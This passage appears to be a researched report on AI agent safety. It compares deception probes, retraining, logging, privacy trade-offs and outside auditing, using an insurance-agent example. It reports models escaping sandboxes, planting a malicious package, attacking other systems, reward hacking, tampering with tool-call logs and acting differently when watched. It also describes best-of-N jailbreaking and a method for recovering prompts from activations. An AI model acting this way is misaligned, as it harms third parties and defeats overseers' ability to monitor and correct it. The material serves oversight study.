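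Probes performed well by themselves in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in safety evaluations. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The paper still concludes that such probes are not yet a robust defence. One reason for caution is that the researchers measured false alarms on chats unrelated to deception, which are relatively easy to recognise as harmless. They also found that a probe could fire when a model honestly confessed to an earlier deception.

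A probe that performs only as well as a text monitor can still be worth adding, because the two might catch different cases. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025) measured how much a text monitor improves when it also receives a probe's scores, and found weak but encouraging improvements. For a company deciding whether to add a probe to its existing text monitor, measuring this improvement is more useful than comparing the two separately.

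The benefit also depends on what is being detected. In the comparison by Alfano and colleagues, the probe for cyber misuse clearly beat the one text monitor they tried. Deception may be harder to detect because it takes different forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that a universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while matching probes to particular kinds of deception could have improved it by 0.108. The larger figure comes from choosing the right probe after the fact, so it is closer to an upper limit than to what a company could expect.

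Mythos 5 would be a difficult case for any of these detectors. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. If it had come to believe the simulation story, a probe trained on deliberate lies might have had nothing to detect.

### Making the behaviour rarer

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to study the behaviour in more models. In the capture-the-flag version, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and a run counted as severely harmful if the model did something like plant a malicious package or break into an outsider's system. In another version, the models had coding tasks they couldn't finish without crossing their sandbox boundary.

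| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

With 150 runs per model, sampling error is about six to eight percentage points either way. The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newest models is much too large to be chance, but the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be. The improvement looks smaller against older models, because Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took severely harmful actions less often than the newest models. Mythos 5 may therefore have been an exception in an otherwise fairly level series. The improvement in sandbox escapes is clearer.

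The results don't show which change made the newer models safer, because Anthropic had removed faulty training tasks, added training on respecting boundaries and changed much else between models. The test also used an automated auditor that adapted to each model and tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

Another complication is that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took severely harmful actions only when they wrote that the environment was a simulation, and in these tests they were right. For these models,

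P(harm) = P(concludes it is a simulation) × P(harm, given that conclusion)

Anthropic reports that both factors were lower for the newer models than for Mythos 5, but doesn't give the numbers. The fall in the second factor is better evidence of caution, since the first could have fallen just because the newer models were worse at recognising a simulation or because the auditor had built a more convincing one.

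Replaying the real transcripts avoids part of this problem, and the improvement in those replays was uneven. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI attack, but it almost always proceeded from the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours.

Two other results come closer to testing a single change to the weights. In a simplified simulation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, none of the production models, including Opus 4.8, carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that training on cheating can lead to attacks, though the change it tests made the model less safe.

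In the other result, training reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with more tasks that teach appropriate boundaries. Some of these tasks are impossible by design and reward the model only for accepting failure. A language model then graded biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the final Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks. The extra tasks therefore seem to have roughly doubled the improvement from ordinary training. The test measured reasoning in simulated scenarios, so it doesn't show how many harmful actions the tasks would have prevented.

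Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with an early set of these boundary tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees found it much more usable. It now regards leaving the tasks out as a mistake. The released version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. For the insurance company, a model that asks fewer questions could be more pleasant to use but also more likely to guess between two law firms.

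## Privacy: what each approach learns about people

The experiments that best explained Anthropic's incidents required complete transcripts of practice exercises. A complete transcript from the insurance company's agent would be more sensitive, because it would include a real customer's medical history and bank details. Probes and changes to the weights don't have to leave a written record, so they may avoid this problem, depending on what the company keeps, who can read it and how much an outsider could reconstruct from it.

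### Whose information the log holds

Besides the customer's file, the log of the misdirected email contains her request, from which a reader could guess that she is in a legal dispute. Her medical history may name her doctor, and an accident report may name another driver. If an employee approved the email, the log may show the employee's name and how many seconds the approval took, which a manager could use to judge the employee's work. The contact search adds details from two law firms, one of which has nothing to do with the case. If a claims handler had used the agent instead of the customer, the log would also contain the handler's instructions.

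The company could cause harm by collecting, keeping, reading or sharing this information. A customer who knows that the agent records everything may leave out a symptom that matters to her claim, even if nobody reads the log. If the company keeps the log, a thief who copies it gets in one place material that would otherwise be spread across the contacts, claims and mail systems. An employee with access for fixing faults could look up a neighbour. If the company sends the log to a contractor to find out why the email went astray, it may disclose the customer's file a second time.

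Chan and colleagues point out that a monitor can check an agent's activity in real time without anyone storing it, just as a filter in a messaging app can delete a harmful message without keeping the chat. By 2024, some cloud providers offered language models to some customers on these terms, although Google's "no-logging" version kept logs for 72 hours.

### Are internal methods more private?

The privacy argument for internal methods is that they should expose less about the people an agent deals with. A log usually has to contain content to be useful, and whoever holds that content can misuse or lose it. A probe can return a score and keep nothing, and a retrained model needs no record of the conversation.

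The insurance company needs some content to establish that the email went to the wrong firm, but it doesn't need to store content to answer every question. The mail tool could compare the address with the customer's record and log only "no match", which would reveal the error without storing the address. This works if someone anticipated the question, but after an unexpected failure, investigators usually need the text.

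The risk the log adds depends on who holds it. The insurance company already has the customer's file in its claims system, so its log is a second copy, though more engineers and software suppliers may be able to open it. If the developer of a hosted model stores the transcript, another company also holds her medical history.

Privacy depends more on whether anyone keeps the material than on whether the safeguard reads text or activations. Comparing a stored log with a probe that stores nothing is not entirely fair to text monitors, which can also discard what they read and keep only their verdict. The content passes through the same computers either way, because a live probe works only when the model has just processed the whole file.

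Even a probe's score can be sensitive on its own. If the insurance company stored scores from a probe that detects high-stakes conversations alongside customer numbers, an employee might be able to identify customers in distress without reading their messages.

Changing the model's weights is arguably the most private approach while the agent is running. For example, a model trained to ask which firm a customer means can do so without anyone recording the conversation. But the developer needs examples to train the model and others to test it.

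Invented examples can replace some of the real ones, as they did when McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes. But the insurance company still needs real emails to measure a probe's false-alarm rate on them. It also has to keep those emails, or collect new ones, to retest the probe after every fine-tuning. An internal method can therefore require the company to keep a small collection of customers' files for longer than it would keep an ordinary log.

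### Recovering a text from its activations

A company that wants to retrain its probe later might store activations instead of text, but those thousands of unlabelled numbers can still reveal information about the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a standard language model's training starts from random weights, as it normally does, the probability that two different prompts produce the same activations at the last token is zero. They also made about 5 billion comparisons between prompts and found no two with the same activations.

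Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text one token at a time. It needs the model's weights and the activations for every token at one layer. The activations for the first token depend only on that token, so the algorithm tries tokens until the model produces matching activations. It then fixes the first token and searches for the second in the same way. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, recovering a ten-token message takes at most

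10 × 32,000 = 320,000 tries

although there are 32,000^10 ≈ 10^45 possible messages. SIPIT also calculates which candidates are most promising. In tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average and recovered every token of every ten-token prompt.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a slower method on GPT-2, a small older model, and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly with its most thorough settings. Most errors were in common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. This is bad for privacy because a reader can guess a missing "the" but not a missing surname. An attacker can also find where the recovery failed, without having the original text, by running the recovered text through the model and comparing the activations.

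In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) considered an outside auditor who receives a model's activations for safety checks and secretly stores them. Using the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the activations from its middle layer, they reconstructed a 4,112-token medical consultation with a token-matching score of about 87 out of 100. In a shorter example, the mistakes included "boyfriend" for "friend".

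An auditor without the weights could train a separate model to translate activations into text, and this method scored about 82 on inputs of roughly 1,000 tokens. Dong and colleagues tried four defences, including adding noise and storing numbers less precisely. None stopped the attacks that work without the weights unless it made the model much less useful.

A model's outputs reveal less about its input. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) reports that no existing method could reliably recover the input from a model's output text or its logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. The paper's own method, which uses logits, recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens. A single probe score contains far less information than a set of logits, so a company that keeps probe scores and deletes the activations isn't keeping a hidden copy of the input.

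Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores activations is handling users' text and should have the data-protection duties that come with it. They note that regulators have not fully dealt with the question. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the original texts into abstract mathematical representations. That argument doesn't cover activations, which the model computes from a particular person's text.

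### Surveillance and the power of large deployers

As agents take over more of people's activities, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to monitor than people because their activity goes through a central party, the deployer. Someone who contacts a bank, a doctor and a solicitor leaves a record with each, but if one agent handles all three contacts, its deployer may have a record of them all. Chan and colleagues warn that whoever collects this information could sell it or use it for excessive surveillance.

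Extending monitoring to agents that people run themselves could concentrate this power further. A few companies dominate the market for rented computing, so requiring them to monitor their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Banks and other services could instead refuse agents that don't come from approved deployers. Users might then have to accept a deployer that logs far more than necessary, or one whose agent works badly in their language.

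Chan and colleagues suggest ways to move control away from deployers. In a data trust, users or representatives accountable to them would decide how anyone may use the records. Open-source tools for attaching identifiers to agents, along with certificates from independent bodies, could let people identify their own agents without going through a large deployer. The precedent is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates for secure websites.

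Access can also vary in how much detail people see and how many records they can open. The insurance company's regulator might receive only monthly totals, while its engineers receive records without names. Someone investigating the misdirected email could get that customer's full record after showing a compelling need, perhaps with approval from an outside adjudicator.

These arrangements work better for logs than for probes. The insurance company can give its log to a trust, but a probe on a hosted model stays with the developer. The developer could score every company's traffic for any property it chose.

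### What an investigator gives up

A company can also make the log less revealing, but each way of doing so makes any later investigation harder. The simplest is to record only metadata, such as the time and the tool used. Chan and colleagues note that knowing an agent used a certain tool may sometimes be enough. Metadata would show an agent sending a thousand emails a minute, but it would not distinguish the misdirected email from any other.

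Software can instead replace names and account numbers with placeholders before storing the text. If it uses them consistently, an investigator can tell that the customer asked for "Firm A" and the agent wrote to "Firm B". But the placeholders hide the similarity between the two names, which caused the mistake. Redaction also doesn't fully protect privacy, since the details of an unusual accident can identify a customer without her name.

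Deleting logs soon after they are recorded limits what a thief can steal and what an employee can look up. It also removes evidence of problems the company has not yet discovered. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, its searches could not have found the incidents that were three and seven months old.

Encryption lets a company keep a log for longer while preventing anyone from reading it until there is an incident. The company could split the key with an outside adjudicator, so that both have to agree before anyone can open the log. In a simplified example where sums wrap around after 9, suppose the key is 7. One party holds a random digit, say 4, and the other holds 3, so the two add up to 7. Neither party can learn anything about the key from its own digit. But nobody can search an encrypted log for problems they don't already suspect, so the company has to run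 its monitors before encrypting it. Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts, for example, would have required decrypting all of them.

If the user or the insurance company holds the log, the developer doesn't need a copy. But the holder may have a reason to destroy it. A hash chain would expose the deletion but couldn't restore the records. Separate logs also make it harder to notice an attacker whose activity is spread across several companies.

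Automated summaries of many conversations are useful for learning how people use an AI system. Anthropic built an early example, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarised each conversation, and software grouped similar summaries. A model then described each group without personal details, and the system dropped groups that were too small. Researchers at Google followed in 2025 with Urania, which adds a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result:

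P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If one customer can change a count by at most 1, the company can meet this condition by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the average size is 2. A month with 200 misdirected emails might appear as 198, which is close enough to show that the company has a problem. But a month with one misdirected file would be almost impossible to tell from a month with none, because the method is designed to hide individual cases.

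### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

AI developers' data retention terms mostly concern the companies that buy access to their models. If the insurance company negotiates "zero data retention", the developer promises not to keep the insurer's prompts or the model's responses. That promise doesn't limit what the insurer keeps about the customer.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and safety classifier outputs. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives Anthropic's main retention rule for its most capable models, such as Fable 5.2. The table shows the main options in late 2026.

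| Arrangement | Who stores the content | What happens to flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI may keep it longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | OpenAI keeps none, with some exceptions | Automated checks assess each interaction separately |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer company | OpenAI receives the type and severity of the alert; the company receives the full alert |
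| Anthropic's most capable models, default | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers may read it |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer company, in its own cloud account | The company's own staff review it |

OpenAI's zero retention option is available for its basic interface for generating responses, but not for its hosted agents service. Data that an agent sends to an outside tool is subject to that tool's own retention policy.

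OpenAI may also store encrypted key/value tensors for up to 24 hours. These are numbers the model has computed from a prompt, and storing them saves it from processing the same text again. Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked cache of this kind as one way an attacker could get the data needed to recover a prompt. Encryption and quick deletion make this less likely.

Zero retention doesn't mean that nobody monitors the traffic. Real-time classifiers can still check each request, but they may miss attacks that span many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is

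1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for this reason in June 2026. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations, and a tamper-proof log records every time a reviewer gets access. Anthropic normally deletes the content after 30 days, but CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that it can keep flagged content for up to two years. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted the policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

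A probe that stores nothing would also struggle to detect attacks spread over many requests. As a compromise, a developer could keep each account's probe scores for 30 days but not the text of its requests. Hundreds of borderline scores from one account would stand out, but without the text, a reviewer would have trouble telling an attack from a course on computer security.

Both companies have since looked for ways to analyse stored conversations without giving their own staff access. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August. The customer either stores the content itself or holds the encryption keys, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. Anthropic announced a similar system on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that companies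 can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys, and that the system does not require review by Anthropic's employees. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in November.

During the transition, some companies can use Anthropic's Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this option to companies' internal business applications, with possible extensions for certain products built on Claude. The option may therefore not cover an insurance agent that talks to the public.

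These systems work well for the misdirected email, because the insurance company wants to find the error and can lawfully read its own customer's file. They work less well when the company itself is misusing the model, because it holds the evidence. OpenAI can act on the alert but can't read the text behind it. If the alert is false, the company may have to clear itself by handing over the content it wanted to protect.

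The technology also has unsolved problems. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes combining encryption with confidential computing, which processes data in a part of the hardware that the operator can't inspect. Remote attestation can then prove to an outsider which program is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Updates are difficult because a monitor has to change as attacks change, and each new version could search people's conversations for something else.

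Both developers also keep exceptions. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular company for certain models, with advance notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store flagged content and have people read it. Under every arrangement, it also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

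Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 organisations, including the largest US banks. People who use Claude through a personal plan don't get these options, and Anthropic already stores their prompts and responses. If the insurance company's customer used a personal agent to write to her solicitor, she could have less control over the record than the company has over its own.

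## Acceptability: who must agree, and who can check

A safeguard is acceptable, as the term is used here, if the affected people and organisations would agree to it and could hold someone to it, whether or not it works. Reading customers' private email might help the insurance company prevent some misdirected files, but few customers would agree to it. They might readily agree to a promise that training has made the agent careful, but they would have trouble holding anyone to that promise.

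### What each party gains and pays

The developer can change its model without asking anyone. The main drawback is a less useful model, which is why Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 without the boundary tasks. Monitoring requires storage and reviewers, and it loses the developer some goodwill among customers. It also produces evidence against the developer, as in 2026, when the most damaging facts about the incidents came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own transcripts.

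A log is useful to a deployer such as the insurance company in a dispute because it can show whether the customer named the wrong firm or the company's own mail tool was at fault. The company has little legal guidance on how much that would matter. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists basic open questions, including whether an agent's actions bind its user to a contract and how to divide liability among users, developers and intermediaries. A change to the model's weights requires no engineering from the company, but the company can't choose the change and may not know about it.

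The customer gains proof of what she authorised if the log records it. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) recommends recording the scope of each authorisation, so that investigators can reconstruct how authority passed through a system as well as what happened. The customer gives up some privacy for this record. A more cautious model would expose less about her, but it might ask her more questions.

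Some affected people never agreed to either approach, such as a firm that receives someone's file by mistake or the other driver named in an accident report. They benefit automatically from a safer model, but a log helps them only if somebody with access opens it. Hugging Face discovered this when its own records didn't show whose agents had attacked it. These people may object to either approach, but they have no contract through which to do so.

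Regulators need to compare companies, because some harms can't be seen in any single log. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads CVs, interviews applicants and makes hiring decisions. Its bias might show only across many employers and after several years. One agent may also offer both legal and financial services, which different regulators oversee. A change to the weights may reduce complaints, but a regulator can't inspect the change unless the developer grants access.

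Companies have volunteered little of this information. The AI Agent Index, a public database, covered 67 agents in early 2025. According to AI Frontiers, it found published safety policies from less than a fifth of developers and outside safety tests from less than a tenth. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by rogue agents in September 2026, METR president Chris Painter said that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

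### Is monitoring easier to accept?

The case for monitoring is that it leaves the product's behaviour unchanged and resembles the audit trails other industries already keep, and that outsiders can check it without access to the model's weights.

Plain logging leaves the product nearly unchanged, but if a monitor can block actions or end tasks, customers will notice when it holds up a correct email. Even a monitor that only observes may affect an agent that knows about it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The change might be welcome if the agent behaves better, but the log would no longer show what the agent would do unobserved.

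Chan and colleagues compare information about agents with the information people already demand when they delegate to other people. Employers supervise staff, shareholders rely on financial audits, and citizens can request government records. The comparison is only partly sound, because that information is mainly about the person doing the work, while an agent's log also holds a great deal about the person it works for. The insurance agent's log, for example, may include the customer's medical history. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for recording the address, the tool and the permission than for recording the attachment.

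Audit trails also rest on the assumption that somebody approved each step. Tang and Saadé argue that with agents, accountability no longer depends on a single click, command or moment of authorisation. The customer approved only her one request, but it led to a search, a choice between two firms and an email. They recommend letting the system revoke authorisation during a task if the agent's behaviour or the circumstances change. That would give her more control than a log does, but it restricts the agent and changes the product.

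Outsiders can check some things without access to the model's weights. An auditor could ask the company to send test emails and compare the log with the mail server's records. Checking whether the monitors would catch a determined agent requires much more access. In October 2026, METR published the results of a test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in March. Both tests required working inside the companies' systems, which few customers or regulators could do.

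### Does a safer model ask nothing of people?

The opposing argument is that people dislike being watched, while a model that simply behaves better asks nothing of them.

Business customers clearly dislike having a developer store their data. Anthropic predicted that its 30-day retention rule would be unpopular, and within three months it announced a system that lets companies hold the data themselves. The companies still keep the records, so this is evidence of an objection to who holds the data more than to recording itself.

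It also contains little about the people whose files pass through an agent. Anthropic designed its system with organisations such as large banks. Tang and Saadé's white paper, which Microsoft funded, drew on interviews, workshops and roundtables with industry practitioners, policymakers and researchers in 2024 and 2025. We can't infer from a bank's willingness to keep its own logs whether its customers would want it to.

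The other half of the argument is weaker, because a safer model does ask something of people. Suppose the insurance company's agent sends 100,000 emails, 20 of them to a wrong address. A retrained version asks for confirmation in 1% of cases and thereby prevents 18 of the errors:

1,000 questions ÷ 18 errors prevented ≈ 56 questions per error

Most customers would probably accept that, but if the model asked about every tenth email, the figure would be about 556, and the company might switch to a model that asked less. Each customer can see exactly what burden the safeguard puts on them, but usually can't see who has read a log.

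A bigger objection is that a developer can change a model without telling anyone. The insurance company may have tested its agent for weeks before letting it write to customers. If the developer then retrains or steers the model, those tests were run on a different model from the one now in use. Telling the company that the new version is "more cautious" wouldn't be enough, because steering one behaviour changed more than twenty others on average in Ong and colleagues' tests. To know what to test again, the company needs the date of the change and a list of the behaviours the developer compared before and after it.

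Users also have to trust the developer's purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could subtly benefit their developers, much as large online platforms favour their own products. The same methods that make an agent more careful about addresses could also make it more likely to recommend a particular repair garage. A customer couldn't detect this bias in one conversation, but an investigator might find it in thousands of logged recommendations. Internal intervention is therefore much easier to accept when someone independent of the developer records what the agent does.

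### Legal duties to log

The most direct legal duty to keep logs is in the European Union's AI Act, and it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, track the system's performance after its sale, and monitor it in use.

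The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act does not specify which fields other systems must record. A company could therefore argue that "sent one email, no error" is a sufficient record, although an entry without the recipient's address would be nearly useless for identifying a risk.

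Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep any of these logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial regulation already requires. Under Article 21, an authority can demand the provider's logs with a reasoned request.

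High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. Answering customers' emails is not a listed use, so the insurance company's agent would probably be exempt unless it also helped set health insurance premiums. This is odd from the customer's point of view, because her medical history is equally exposed in both cases.

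The logging duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

None of these articles requires a company to read or change a model's activations. The Act requires results, such as an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and human oversight. Article 55 requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't prescribe a technique. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers lists examples, including filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and fine-tuning a model to refuse some requests. The code therefore includes internal intervention as an option but doesn't require it.

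The logging duty is easier to enforce than a robustness requirement. An authority can ask for six months of logs and check whether any are missing. To judge whether a model is robust enough, it has to decide how to test the model and what result would be acceptable.

Some commitments to outside checks are voluntary rather than required by law. In 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the accord alongside the company's own earlier commitment.

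### Checking from outside

An outsider can test a log and a model in much the same way. Suppose a log omits 1% of the agent's emails at random, or the model picks the wrong firm in 1% of ambiguous cases. The chance that n independent tests all miss the problem is 0.99^n. To bring this below 5%, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

or 299 tests. This requires no access to the weights, and an insurer or a regulator could easily afford it.

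However, the two results are not equally trustworthy. Logging software handles a test email just as it handles a real one, unless somebody has rigged it, while a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Cotra (2026) describes a related problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. When companies report alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to game the benchmarks.

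Someone who wants to know what changed inside the model needs the weights or the training records. A hash of the weights can prove that the insurance company still uses the model an auditor tested, but not that the model is safe. It also can't prove that a steering vector is switched on, because steering is part of the surrounding software.

Logs can also be compromised. In OpenAI's tests, agents tampered with the system that carries out tool calls. METR argued in October 2026 that, as AI systems begin to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, companies should treat the tools they use to observe these systems as security-critical infrastructure. Before relying on a log, an auditor therefore has to check who or what could have altered it.

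Testing a finished model also comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alert. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need to work within the company, with the same access as employees.

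### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic began giving METR staff access of this kind in October 2026. Six people received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspector.

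METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

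These terms improve on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto their review or redact any part of it. Their only source was the company's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback did not change their conclusions.

METR had more access but could publish less of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, not only the narrow categories it had described in October. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could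 help other AI developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The disagreement suggests that METR was not just repeating the company's view.

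Cotra objects that readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement. She thinks outside evaluators are valuable, but doubts that the field is ready to "verify" or "audit" much, because companies don't make standardised safety claims and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If experts keep their evidence private while the methods are this immature, other researchers can't find their mistakes or develop better standards. METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence in the October assessment, so other experts might well have read it differently.

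METR also depends to some extent on AI companies. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but AI companies have also given it access to their models and free use of them. A company that disliked METR's findings could decline to renew its access.

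### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The table compares two of these pilots with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Team and duration | What it examines |
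|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to employees' | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with scoped access | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |

Apollo's pilot is relevant to both approaches to safety. Apollo examines whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their controls, which is a question about changes to the weights, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower effort to find out how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

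Accounts differ on how much access OpenAI gives its outside assessors. A Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, describes the access as deep and says the assessors can consult internal models, source code and training data. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not fulfil that promise. Both descriptions of the access may be accurate, because an assessor could see a lot of material within its scope and still have no right to follow a lead outside it.

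Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. Within three weeks, on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. If Apollo had not been free to disclose this, readers could have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

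In October 2026, METR proposed assessing models' alignment using a company's internal transcripts together with access to the models. The combination makes sense after that year's incidents. Transcripts show what agents did outside tests, and access to the model lets an assessor change part of a transcript and see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Neither step requires probes or steering, so an outside team could check a developer's claims about retraining without its own tools for reading activations.

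The proposal doesn't remove the limits on publication. Internal transcripts may contain customers' data, unreleased research or instructions for an attack, so other outsiders would often have to accept a description of the evidence. A test that only six people in one office can run is also hard for others to repeat. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

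All of these agreements also put assessors inside AI developers, so the insurance company's customer would still have no one independent to check the mail tool that accepted any address, or to tell her who has opened her file since.
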